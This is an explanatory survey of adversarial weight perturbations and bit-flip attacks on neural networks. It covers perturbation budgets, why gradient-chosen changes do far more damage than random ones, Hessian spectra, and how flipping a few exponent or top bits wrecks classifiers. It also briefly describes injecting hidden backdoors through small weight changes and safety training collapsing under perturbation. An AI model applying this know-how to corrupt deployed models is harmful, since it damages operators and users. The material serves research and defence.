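# Adversarial weight perturbations and bit-flip attacks on neural networks

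## What is a weight perturbation, and when is it adversarial?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training. A weight perturbation is a change to these numbers, made either after training or temporarily, during a single training step. Many perturbations are accidents or side effects, such as when a memory cell fails or an engineer rounds the weights so that the network fits on a phone. A perturbation is adversarial when a person or a search procedure chooses it for the harm it does or the behaviour it produces.

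Trained networks tolerate random changes to their weights far better than deliberately chosen ones. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) ruined an image classifier by flipping 13 carefully chosen bits out of 93 million, whereas flipping 100 random bits reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. Two different views of trained networks fit this result, and much of the research on weight perturbations bears on which is right.

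### A network with two weights

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training example, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2. The loss measures how wrong the network is on its data. Here it can be the squared error, (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². When both weights are 0.5, the output is 1 and the loss is 1.

The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. At (0.5, 0.5) it is (−2, −2), so raising either weight lowers the loss. Training by gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient. A step of one tenth of the gradient leads to (0.7, 0.7), where the loss is 0.36, and further steps bring the weights closer to (1, 1), where the loss is zero.

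Weight space has one dimension per weight, and each point in it is one complete setting of the network. For this network it is a plane, and the loss can be plotted as a height above it. Starting from (1, 1), a move of (0.1, 0.1) gives an output of 2.2 and a loss of 0.04, while a move of the same length, (0.1, −0.1), leaves the loss at zero. So (1, 1) has a loss-raising direction and a loss-preserving direction. The loss-preserving move still changes the output on the input (1, 0) from 1 to 1.1, but the training loss doesn't measure this change because that input wasn't in the training data.

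Real networks stack many such units in layers, with a nonlinear step between them, and average the loss over a large set of examples. Their weight spaces have millions or billions of dimensions. The same terms still apply, because we can join all of a network's weights into one long vector and treat it as a point, as Evans and Tanner (2026) do in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*.

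A weight perturbation can raise a classifier's loss without changing its accuracy. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. Evans and Tanner illustrate this with a small network that classifies points on a plane. A slight change to its last layer narrows the margin but doesn't change the answer. At some critical size, the change reduces the margin to zero and the answer is about to switch.

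### How large is a perturbation?

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, write a perturbation as a vector **a** added to the weight vector **w**, so that the network runs on **w** + **a**. Any weight vector can turn into any other if **a** is large enough, so the interesting claims all concern perturbations within some limit, the perturbation budget. Researchers mostly use three kinds:

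- L2, the length of **a**: square every change, add up the squares and take the root.
- L∞ (L-infinity), the largest change to any single weight.
- L0, the number of weights that change at all.

These can disagree wildly. Here are three perturbations of a network with one million weights.

| Perturbation | Length (L2) | Largest single change (L∞) | Weights changed (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.001 to every weight | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |
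| Add 0.1 to each of 100 weights | 1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Add 1 to one weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three perturbations have the same length. A limit of 0.01 on the change to any single weight would allow only the one that changes every weight, and a limit of 1,000 changed weights would allow only the other two.

The appropriate budget depends on where the change comes from. Rounding shifts nearly every weight slightly, so L∞ fits it well. Memory faults change few weights but may change them by a lot, so L0 is the natural measure. Sun and colleagues allow both kinds of limit at once, with a fixed size for **a** and a maximum number of changed weights.

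The term "small perturbation" is also of little use without the budget, because weights differ in scale and networks differ in size. A change of 0.01 barely alters a weight of 2 but triples a weight of 0.005. For this reason, *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) sets its L∞ budget as a fraction of each weight, while Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, give each layer its own limit. A perturbation's L2 length also grows with the number of weights, so random noise of about 0.005 per weight has a length of roughly 420 in a network with seven billion weights.

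### Who or what does the choosing?

Two perturbations of the same size can be chosen in very different ways. The least informed method is to draw one at random, usually as Gaussian noise, without using the loss or the gradient.

A second method is to choose the perturbation that raises the loss most within a given budget. Sun and colleagues define their measure of vulnerability as that maximum rise, the largest possible value of L(**w** + **a**) − L(**w**). Nobody can try every **a**, so in practice the worst case is estimated from the gradient, **g**. A small perturbation changes the loss by roughly **a** · **g**, the sum of each weight's change times its gradient entry. If the perturbation's length is limited, the best choice under this approximation is to move straight along the gradient. Under an L∞ limit, every weight moves by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of its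 gradient entry. If only *n* weights may change, the best choice is to change the *n* with the largest gradient entries.

A fair comparison of random and adversarial perturbations keeps their size the same. Sun and colleagues use the same formula for both, but replace the gradient with a random vector in the random case. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, take many gradient steps to find a harmful direction, then rescale the result to the length of typical random noise. The difference in damage then comes from the choice of direction, and it is usually very large.

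The attacker may instead want a particular behaviour without visible damage. The standard example is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd word or a patch of pixels. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) looked for weights close to the original ones that would make the network answer ordinary inputs as before but give the attacker's answer when the trigger was added. Measuring accuracy on ordinary inputs, known as clean accuracy, therefore doesn't reveal the backdoor.

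In the two-weight network, hiding the attack requires a larger weight change. Suppose an attacker wants the input (1, 0) to produce 1.5 instead of 1. The shortest change that does this is (0.5, 0), with a length of 0.5, but it also raises the output on the training example from 2 to 2.5. The only change that achieves the attacker's goal and keeps the training output at 2 is (0.5, −0.5). It lies entirely along the loss-preserving direction and has a length of about 0.71, which makes it about 40% longer than the first change. Evans and Tanner study the general problem of finding the smallest weight change that gives chosen outputs on some inputs and preserves the outputs on the rest.

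An earlier form of this attack changes the input instead of the weights. An adversarial input contains a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network err, and it is found by the same search with the weights held fixed. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini explains that training follows the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss, while an attack follows the gradient with respect to the input to raise it. In his example, a classifier labels a photograph of a tabby cat as guacamole with 99% confidence after a change that people can hardly see. Garg and colleagues applied the idea to weights, where the consequences are broader because one changed weight can affect every answer the network gives afterwards.

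### How computers store weights

So far we have treated weights as numbers that can change by any amount. In memory, each weight is stored as a string of bits, so a fault or attack that flips one bit can only change it to certain values, which depend on the number format.

Many deployed networks use quantised weights, which are stored as small integers, often of 8 bits, with one scale factor shared by a group of weights. In the scheme of Rakin and colleagues, a layer's scale is its largest weight divided by 127. If the largest weight is 0.508, one integer step is worth 0.004, and a stored 85 represents 0.34.

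The integers use two's complement, the usual way to write negative numbers in binary. From left to right, the eight bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 85 is written 01010101. Inverting the leftmost bit adds −128 and gives −43. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate an attack. With the scale above, the weight changes from 0.34 to −0.172. Inverting the rightmost bit instead would change it by only 0.004.

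This gives another kind of budget, the number of inverted bits, which also doesn't correspond simply to the others. *DeepNcode* (2024), which proposes a defence against such attacks, gives 4-bit examples. Going from 7 to 6 takes one flip (0111 to 0110), but the equally small change from −7 to −6 takes two (1001 to 1010). Flipping only the leftmost bit of 7 gives −1, which is eight steps away.

The other common format is the 32-bit floating-point number, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent and 23 hold the digits. Inverting the last digit bit of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while inverting the top bit of its exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. Rakin and colleagues found in simulation that one such exponent flip in a randomly chosen weight could wreck an image classifier. Because floating-point networks were too easy to attack,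 they turned to quantised ones, in which an 8-bit weight can never leave its narrow range.

Quantised networks are rarely 8-bit throughout, though. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* that common software keeps some small groups of parameters at 32 bits. These include biases, which are constants added to a unit's output, and the normalisation weights that rescale signals inside language models. These parameters are a tiny share of the total, so keeping them at 32 bits takes little memory.

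### What a white-box attacker knows

Random noise can be drawn without any knowledge of the network, but computing a gradient requires the actual weights. Most research on chosen perturbations therefore assumes a white-box attacker, one with access to the network's internals.

Papers differ in how much access to the model they assume the attacker has. *T-BFA* (2020), which covers attacks that aim at particular wrong answers, assumes the attacker has the weights, the gradients and some test data, but not the training data or the training settings. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) assumes more access, with an attacker who knows the architecture, the weights and their location in memory, and can flip any bit. Abumandour and colleagues compare eight earlier attacks on stored weights. All eight need at least partial knowledge of the weights, but four do not need test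 data.

These are strong assumptions to make about a particular server, and an attack that needs all of them may never happen. Researchers can still use such attacks to understand networks, because they always have white-box access to their own models. Carlini defends the adversarial viewpoint by arguing that if an adversary who is trying to cause a failure can't do it, chance won't do it either. But an attacker's success proves only that a harmful point exists nearby, and doesn't show whether anything other than an attacker would ever reach it.

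### Two readings of the same surroundings

Sun and colleagues describe the neighbourhood of trained weights as "generally flattish except for certain steep directions". Chen and colleagues report something similar for large language models. Moving the weights in a random direction hardly changes performance for some distance, which grows with model size, but moving them in the worst direction makes performance drop abruptly. Researchers can accept these findings and still disagree about how to describe the region around a trained network's weights.

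On the benign reading, a network generally still works well with weights near its trained ones, and the steep directions are oddities that matter only if somebody pushes the weights along them. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) lends this some support. It found that chat models' safety training held under random perturbations within a region around the original weights, but failed abruptly at the edge. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) makes the boldest claim of this kind, that random perturbations around large pretrained language models often *improve* performance on a given task. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gains, but matched or beat them on most reasoning tasks by freezing the weights and adding a random bias to the output scores. The gains may therefore have little to do with the weights near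 the trained ones.

On the unsearched reading, many harmful points lie near the trained weights, and the surroundings seem safe only because neither random noise nor ordinary training searches for them. Training lowers the loss at the current weights, but its objective has no term for the loss at nearby weights or for behaviour on inputs absent from the data. In the two-weight network, every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 has a perfect training loss, including (50, −48), where the network outputs 50 for the input (1, 0).

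Under both readings, a small random step will usually do no harm, so random trials alone can't tell them apart. Their predictions differ when a gradient determines the direction of the step. If the benign reading is right, further training on harmless data should stay in the flat region and preserve earlier abilities, and larger models should be safer to alter. Training that searches for nearby weights that perform badly, and corrects for them, should help little because there would be little to correct.

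If networks seem robust to weight perturbations only because no one has searched for the harmful ones, a competent search should find serious harm within a small perturbation budget in almost any network, however large, that wasn't trained to resist it. Adding such a search to training should then make a real difference to the resulting network. The gradient in an ordinary training run might also happen to align with a harmful direction and move the weights that way without an attacker.

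## Why does a chosen perturbation do damage that a random one of the same size does not?

Much of the difference comes from geometry. In a space with millions of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any direction picked in advance, including the one in which the loss increases fastest. How much damage a perturbation in that direction does depends on the network and must be measured.

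### When the gradient decides

Sun and colleagues start from the standard second-order expansion of the loss. For a small perturbation **a** of the weights **w**,

L(**w** + **a**) − L(**w**) ≈ **a** · **g** + ½ **a**ᵀH**a**

The term **a** · **g** is the earlier gradient estimate, which treats the slope of the loss as constant. The term ½ **a**ᵀH**a** corrects for curvature, the change in that slope along the perturbation. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column per weight.

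Suppose the slope accounts for most of the change in the loss. If **a** has length e and the gradient **g** has length G, then **a** · **g** equals eG times the cosine of the angle between them. An attacker who moves straight along the gradient makes that cosine 1 and raises the loss by about eG.

The cosine is tiny for a random direction. We can write the direction as a vector of length 1 with k entries, one per weight. The squares of the entries add up to 1, and the entries all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/k. We can choose the axes so that one of them points along the gradient, and the entry on that axis is then the cosine. Its typical size is 1/√k, so the random step changes the loss by about eG/√k and is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

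In a network with a million weights, if the gradient has length 1 and the step has length 0.1, the chosen step raises the loss by 0.1, while a random step typically changes it by about 0.0001. The ratio between the two effects is about √k, where k is the number of weights, so in a network with two weights the chosen step typically has only about 1.4 times the effect of a random one.

Drawing more random perturbations doesn't help much. Sun and colleagues derive the exact distribution of the cosine's size x, whose density is proportional to (1 − x²) raised to the power (k − 3)/2. For large k this is very close to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√k. With a million weights, a draw that reaches even 1% of the worst case is ten standard deviations from zero. A computer trying a billion directions a second would take about two million years, on average, to find one.

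They also ran a small version of this search, taking 10,000 random steps of length 0.0005 from the weights of a trained language model. Of these steps, 99.5% changed the loss by less than 0.00007. For a step of the same length along the gradient, eG is 0.044, more than 600 times as much. The random changes were nearly three times larger than the formula predicted, but that error is small compared with a factor of 600.

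### When curvature decides

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a well-trained network may have little gradient left. At an exact minimum, G is zero, so the slope term predicts no damage in any direction and only the curvature term remains.

The Hessian has k perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature of the loss along it. A step of length e along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λe², so the worst step follows the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. A random step of length e has a component along every eigenvector, and each component's square averages e²/k, so the average rise is ½e² times the *average* eigenvalue.

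The network with two weights and the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² is a small example. Its Hessian has an eigenvalue of 4 along the loss-raising direction (1, 1) and 0 along the loss-preserving direction (1, −1). The step (0.1, 0.1) from the minimum at (1, 1) has a squared length of 0.02, so it raises the loss by ½ × 4 × 0.02 = 0.04, which matches direct calculation. The average eigenvalue is 2, so a random step of the same length raises the loss half as much on average.

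Suppose a network has a million weights, with one eigenvalue of 100 and 999,999 eigenvalues of 0.01, and e is 0.1. The chosen step raises the loss by 0.5, roughly 10,000 times the random step's average of about 0.00005. The steep direction accounts for only about 1% of that average increase, and the shallow directions account for the rest because there are so many of them.

In the slope argument, high dimension alone makes a chosen step more damaging than a random one. This isn't true at a minimum of the loss. If all million eigenvalues were 0.01, the loss would rise equally in every direction, and chosen and random steps of the same size would do the same damage. A gap at a minimum requires an uneven spectrum (the full set of eigenvalues), so the spectra of real networks matter a lot.

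### The spectra of trained networks

A network with ten million weights has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries, too many to calculate one by one. But a program can multiply the Hessian by a vector without constructing the full matrix. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, do this 90 times, starting from a random vector, and build a small matrix from the results. Its eigenvalues give a good estimate of how the full Hessian's eigenvalues are distributed. On a network with 15,910 weights, where they could also calculate the exact spectrum, the estimate matched it closely.

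They applied the method to two common families of image classifier, ResNet and VGG, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a far larger collection usually sorted into a thousand classes. Large negative eigenvalues dominate the spectrum before training and disappear within the first 1% of training. After that, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues are close to zero, so a network with ten million weights has fewer than a thousand that are not.

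The few large eigenvalues, called outliers, had already turned up in much smaller networks. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) recounts that earlier measurements had often found as many outliers as the data had classes. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) confirmed that VGG11, a classifier with 28 million weights, also has a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few outliers. It attributes the many eigenvalues at zero to the network having far more weights than training images, of which there were 50,000. So few images leave most combinations of weights unconstrained.

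Theorists disagree about where the outliers come from. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) derives the gap between the outliers and the bulk from a deep network's layers, by multiplying out their weight matrices. Each dominant eigenvalue is a sum with one term per layer, while each eigenvalue in the bulk has a single term, so the gap grows with the number of layers. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) treats a trained network as a slightly distorted version of a more symmetric one, whose Hessian has large groups of identical eigenvalues. The distortion splits these groups and produces the bulk and the outliers. This account applies to image classifiers and to transformers, the design behind today's language models.

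Ghorbani and colleagues found, however, that the outlier eigenvalues depend heavily on batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using the average and spread of the current batch of examples. Without it, the outliers are far larger than the other eigenvalues, and nearly all of the gradient lies in the space spanned by the ten most sharply curved directions. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore also moves in those directions, so slope and curvature both raise the loss. With batch normalisation, the outliers are much less extreme and the gradient is much less concentrated in those directions.

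Although each is small, the eigenvalues close to zero made up almost half of the total curvature in a ResNet without batch normalisation. On ImageNet, negative eigenvalues remained at the end of training, so the network never reached a minimum. Their total size was 0.434, against 0.449 for the positive ones. The two nearly cancel in the average that determines the expected effect of a random step, but an attacker can choose the direction with the largest positive eigenvalue. All these measurements come from image classifiers, so the proportions may not hold for language models.

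### Chosen and random changes in five networks

Sun and colleagues compared the two kinds of perturbation on five tasks. They also proved that as the budget shrinks, the gradient step's damage approaches the worst-case damage. The proof requires the loss to be convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth near the trained weights, and a network whose Hessian still has negative eigenvalues there doesn't meet the convexity condition. For such a network, the gradient results are best read as a lower bound on the worst-case damage, since the worst perturbation does at least as much damage as any already found.

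Their theorem on random perturbations limits the length of the step (L2), but their main experiments limit the largest change to any single weight (L∞). Under an L∞ limit of ε, every weight in the chosen step adds to the damage, which totals ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. The random step moves every weight up or down by ε at random, so most contributions cancel and the total is typically εG. The ratio between the two totals is √k, as before, if the gradient is spread evenly over the weights, and smaller if a few weights hold most of it.

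The results below allow every weight to change. "Unchanged" means within 0.1 of the original score.

| Network and measure | Original | Random, 0.001 | Chosen, 0.001 | Random, 0.01 | Chosen, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 on ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 72.5 | unchanged | 22.2 | 30.3 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | 94.3 | unchanged | 36.1 | 75.1 | 10.0 |
| Transformer translating German to English, BLEU score | 35.33 | unchanged | 33.62 | 34.82 | 0.17 |
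| Sentence parser, words attached correctly (%) | 87.3 | unchanged | 80.6 | 79.8 | 6.1 |
| LSTM language model, log perplexity (lower is better) | 4.25 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | 4.52 |

At a size of 0.001, the chosen perturbation cuts the ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 72.5% to 22.2%, while the random one leaves it unchanged. At 0.01, the chosen perturbation cuts accuracy to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among a thousand classes, and the random one cuts it to 30.3%. Because ImageNet is so large, the researchers computed the gradient on the same validation images they used to measure accuracy, which may overstate the attack's effect. They used training data for the other networks, and the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy still collapsed.

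Random noise does as much damage as a chosen perturbation when both are large enough. At a limit of 0.1, both methods reduce the two classifiers to guessing and the parser and the translation model to a score of zero. The curvature term explains why. When each of the k weights moves by ε, the squared length of the step is kε², and this k cancels the k in the denominator of the average eigenvalue. The expected rise in loss from curvature is then ½ε² times the sum of all the eigenvalues, so millions of tiny curvatures can add up to a large rise. This rise also grows with the square of ε, while the slope term grows only linearly.

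A gap of several hundredfold in loss therefore doesn't mean that random noise must be several hundred times larger to do the same damage. On ImageNet, noise ten times larger was nearly enough.

The LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads text one word at a time, is the least fragile of the five networks. A chosen change of 0.01 per weight raises its log perplexity only from 4.25 to 4.52. At 0.1 per weight, a chosen change raises it to 13.25, while a random one raises it only to 4.43. Guessing every word in the 10,000-word vocabulary with equal probability would score about 9.2, so the LSTM does much worse than guessing after the chosen change. Chosen changes do serious damage to the LSTM only at this larger size, at which even random changes destroy the other four networks.

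When only 100 weights may change, the attacker has a further advantage, because the gradient also shows which weights to pick. Changing 100 chosen weights by 0.1 each cut the ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 67.5%, and changing them by 1 each cut it to 0.1%. Changing 100 random weights had no visible effect at 1 each and wrecked the network only at 10 each. The parser was even more sensitive, falling from 87.3% to 64.6% when 100 chosen weights changed by just 0.01 each. Excluding the LSTM, the CIFAR-10 classifier was the most robust of the image and text-processing networks. Changes of 1 per weight did not harm it, and at 10 per weight its accuracy was 44.8% after the chosen change and 77.1% after the random one.

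Sun and colleagues attacked one component at a time and found that normalisation layers were the most fragile in both the ResNet and the translation model. These layers rescale everything that passes through them, so a small error there can disrupt the whole network. Convolutions, which apply the same few weights all over an image, were more sensitive than fully connected layers. Word embeddings and attention layers were relatively robust, though the researchers say they can't yet explain why attention is.

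The damage also depended on which layers were attacked. With 100 changed weights and a total length of 2, an attack on the first of the ResNet's four blocks cut ImageNet accuracy to 51.6%, while the same budget in the last block cut it to 64.2%. In the translation model's decoder, the last layer was more vulnerable than the first, and the difference was much larger. The same budget left a score of 33.86 when spent in the first layer and 1.97 in the last.

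Other figures from the same study suggest that the gradient is concentrated in relatively few weights. ResNet-34 has about 21 million weights, so moving each by 0.0001 makes a step of length 0.46. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93.3% after a chosen step of that kind, but 71.4% after a step less than half as long (0.2) straight along the gradient. Both steps used the gradient, but the L∞ limit forced the attacker to put most of the first step's length into weights that hardly mattered. The measured gap between chosen and random perturbations therefore depends a good deal on which norm the researcher limits.

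### What dimension explains, and what it doesn't

The same slope term describes adversarial inputs if **a** is a change to the input instead of the weights. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) used it in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* to study how vulnerability grows with image size.

A unit that takes d pixels as input usually starts training with random weights of about 1/√d, which keeps signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. The unit's gradient with respect to each pixel is the weight on that pixel, so it is also about 1/√d. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction changes the unit's output by about ε/√d per pixel, or ε√d in total, so four times as many pixels means twice the damage. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth holds for a broad class of untrained networks, almost regardless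 of their design.

To see whether the effect survives training, they enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels a side to as many as 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds dimensions but no information. Networks trained on the larger images were as accurate as before, but their vulnerability still grew with √d. Training on adversarial inputs weakened this growth, and enough of that training removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to suffer.

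A large dimension explains why random perturbations are nearly orthogonal to the gradient, but it doesn't determine how steep the gradient is after training or how much the loss can rise before the network's answers change. If G were 0.0001 in the example of a million weights, the chosen step would still raise the loss a thousand times as much as the random one, but both would be harmless.

The damage also depends on how many dimensions the attacker can use. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) confines the changes to a subspace, a limited set of directions, while keeping the image size fixed at 224 pixels a side, or 150,528 numbers. As a rough estimate from the slope term, a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions captures about a tenth of the gradient's length, because the captured length grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. The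 attacker therefore keeps about 10% of the gain, which is still about 39 times the gain from a random step.

In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) compared adversarial and random changes to input images. For each image that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, Rossolini drew up to 700,000 random changes of a fixed size and counted the image as misclassified if any of them caused an error. Attacks still caused errors on far more images, except at large sizes, where the rates became comparable.

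Random noise can miss adversarial inputs even when they aren't isolated points surrounded by harmless ones. Rossolini tested how isolated they are by biasing random noise towards the attack's direction and raising the bias until a quarter of the draws caused an error. For a standard attack of length 1 on ImageNet, this happened when the cosine between the noise and the attack was only about 0.17, assuming the usual 224-pixel images, so the range of harmful directions is fairly wide. But unbiased noise in 150,528 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.0026 with the attack, so random draws still miss that range.

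### Training for a smaller gradient

If the worst case is about eG, training can try to make G smaller. At each training step, Sun and colleagues compute the gradient, temporarily move the weights a short way in the harmful direction, and train on an equal mix of the loss there and the loss at the original weights. For small moves, this amounts to penalising the gradient's length if the budget is L2, or the sum of its entries' absolute values if the budget is L∞. Sharpness-aware minimisation and adversarial weight perturbation, two better-known training methods, also take a nearby bad point into account when updating the weights.

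The training method made all five tested networks more robust, including the larger classifier, for which the researchers used Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. After a chosen step of length 0.2, the CIFAR-10 classifier kept 87.9% accuracy, up from 71.4% without the method. After a step of length 1, the translation model scored 31.25, up from 11.17. The LSTM improved most. A step of length 18 raised its perplexity from 70 to 452 under the original training, but a step of the same length left it at 70.6 under the new training.

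Performance with unperturbed weights also improved, with CIFAR-10 accuracy rising from 94.3% to 96.1%, though temporary perturbations that were too large harmed it. The networks had the same number of weights before and after, which suggests that having many weights does not make the steep directions unavoidable.

Still, accuracy also collapsed with the new training method, though it took a larger perturbation. At a length of 0.5, the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell to 13.8% with ordinary training and 21.4% with the new method.

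### What can theory guarantee?

Proving that no harmful perturbation exists within a given budget requires a bound that covers every perturbation within that budget, including those that no search has found.

Tsai and colleagues give such a bound for the margin between two classes when each weight in a layer may change by at most ε. The last layer is the easiest case. Suppose it receives 500 signals of 0.2 each, which add up to 100. The worst perturbation subtracts ε from every weight that feeds the correct class's score and adds ε to every weight that feeds the other class's score, so the margin shrinks by 2ε × 100, or 0.2 when ε = 0.001. If the 1,000 weights moved up or down at random instead, the margin would typically change by 0.006. The ratio is about 32, or √1,000. Calculating it here requires no approximation of the loss, because the last layer only multiplies and adds.

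A disturbance in an earlier layer passes through all the later ones. At each of these, the bound multiplies it by the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one unit, except at the last layer, where it multiplies it by the total difference between the two classes' weights. If a unit has 1,000 inputs with weights of about 0.03, the sum is 30, and five such layers multiply the bound by more than 24 million. For a real disturbance to grow that much, its signs would have to match those of the weights in every layer. The bound is valid, but in a deep network it may guarantee safety only for changes too small to be of interest.

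Tsai and colleagues analyze networks whose layers multiply by a weight matrix and then apply a function that never gives negative values, never decreases and never enlarges the difference between two inputs. One such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They don't assume any particular training method, so an ordinary trained ReLU network meets the conditions. They also extend the analysis to convolutional networks, but the attention layers of a transformer don't fit the form.

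*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) gives a more optimistic result for very wide ReLU networks. The signals inside such a network barely change when the weights move a limited distance from their random starting values. This holds for every perturbation within the limit, including adversarial ones, and the effect doesn't grow exponentially with the number of layers. The result is part of a proof explaining why gradient descent can fit its training data perfectly. Training picks new weights in a way that depends on the starting ones, so a result about independent random noise wouldn't have been enough.

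The conditions are much more demanding than those of Tsai and colleagues. No two training examples may be identical, which is easily met, but the number of units per layer must exceed a large polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and the inverse of the smallest distance between two examples. Even if that polynomial were just the number of examples, CIFAR-10 would need layers of 50,000 units, far wider than those of the networks people train on it. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are large and may not apply to practical networks, and that training often moves the weights farther than they allow. In their experiments, following the gradient still worked beyond that distance, but successful training is little evidence about the worst perturbation of a trained network.

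Even a network that met every condition wouldn't be safe from a chosen perturbation. The theorem keeps the signals in the hidden layers nearly constant, but the output layer sums contributions from very many units, so small changes that all push the output the same way can add up to a different answer. Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out that perturbations within their limit can change the outputs completely. Their proof that training works depends on this, because gradient descent has to turn a random network into one that fits all its data without leaving the region. The reverse change is just as small, so every network trained under these conditions is close to a useless one, the random network it started from.

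## How can a few flipped bits destroy an image classifier?

How far a flipped bit moves a weight depends on the bit's position and on the number format. In an 8-bit weight with a scale of 0.01, flipping the top bit turns a stored 5 into −123, so the weight moves from 0.05 to −1.23, close to its minimum of −1.28.

In 32-bit floating point, turning on the top exponent bit multiplies the same weight by 2¹²⁸, to about 1.7 × 10³⁷. An attacker can therefore wreck a floating-point network by flipping one bit in almost any of a huge number of weights, but usually has to search for several damaging flips in a quantised network.

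### One flip in a floating-point network

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, measured how often a single flip does serious harm. In each of 19 image classifiers, they flipped one bit at a time, measured the accuracy and restored the bit. They called a weight vulnerable if at least one of its bits, when flipped alone, lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10% of its original value, so a network that started at 90% would have to fall below 81%.

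Eight of the networks classified handwritten digits and were small enough for the researchers to test every bit of every weight. The same test on VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights, would have taken about 942 days, so they tested only some of the bits in the larger networks. On CIFAR-10 they flipped only exponent bits, and on ImageNet they flipped only the top exponent bit in each of 20,000 randomly chosen weights. Because these tests can miss damaging bits, they can understate a network's fragility but not overstate it.

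In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. Every network also had at least one weight where a bit flip reduced its accuracy by more than 90%. Doubling the width of the layers left the vulnerable share at about half, so wider networks have more vulnerable weights in total.

The share is close to half because ReLU replaces negative signals with zero. Trained weights mostly lie between −1 and 1, where the top exponent bit is 0, and flipping that bit to 1 makes the weight enormous. If the weight is positive, the unit outputs a signal large enough to overwhelm all the others. If it is negative, the unit's sum usually becomes negative and ReLU sets it to zero. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 only shrinks the weight towards zero, and Hong and colleagues found no harmful flips of this kind.

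They tested this explanation by changing the activation function. When they trained one digit network with a variant of ReLU that lets negative signals through, the vulnerable share rose from 50% to 99%. When they capped every signal at 6 instead, it fell to 1.4%. This suggests that the damage comes mainly from the runaway signal and depends little on what the weight contributed before, so an attacker can use nearly any positive weight.

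An attacker who flips a random bit will usually miss the top exponent bit, which is one of 32 in each weight. Hong and colleagues estimate that a random flip in VGG16 has a 1.3% chance of doing serious damage. If the flips are independent, 100 of them have about a 74% chance of including at least one that does.

### Why quantised weights need several flips

A bit flip can't make an 8-bit weight this large. In Rakin and colleagues' scheme, the largest weight in a layer is 127 steps and the top bit is worth 128, so one flip moves a weight by at most about the size of the layer's largest weight. A unit typically adds up hundreds or thousands of products, so changing one weight by that much rarely changes the sum much.

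Hong and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5, a small digit classifier. They found that 49% of the weights in its floating-point version were vulnerable to a single flip. After converting the weights to 8-bit integers, they tested all 62,600 again and found none vulnerable.

Several flips can still destroy a classifier when one can't, if their errors push the network the same way, but the errors from random flips almost never do. One bit in eight is a top bit, which changes a weight the most when flipped. The 100 random flips that barely harmed Rakin and colleagues' 8-bit ResNet-18 would therefore include 12 or 13 top-bit flips on average, about as many as the 13 chosen flips that destroyed the same network. Most of the attacker's advantage must therefore come from knowing *which* weights to change. *DeepHammer* (2020) also found that an 8-bit ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 tolerates random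 flips well.

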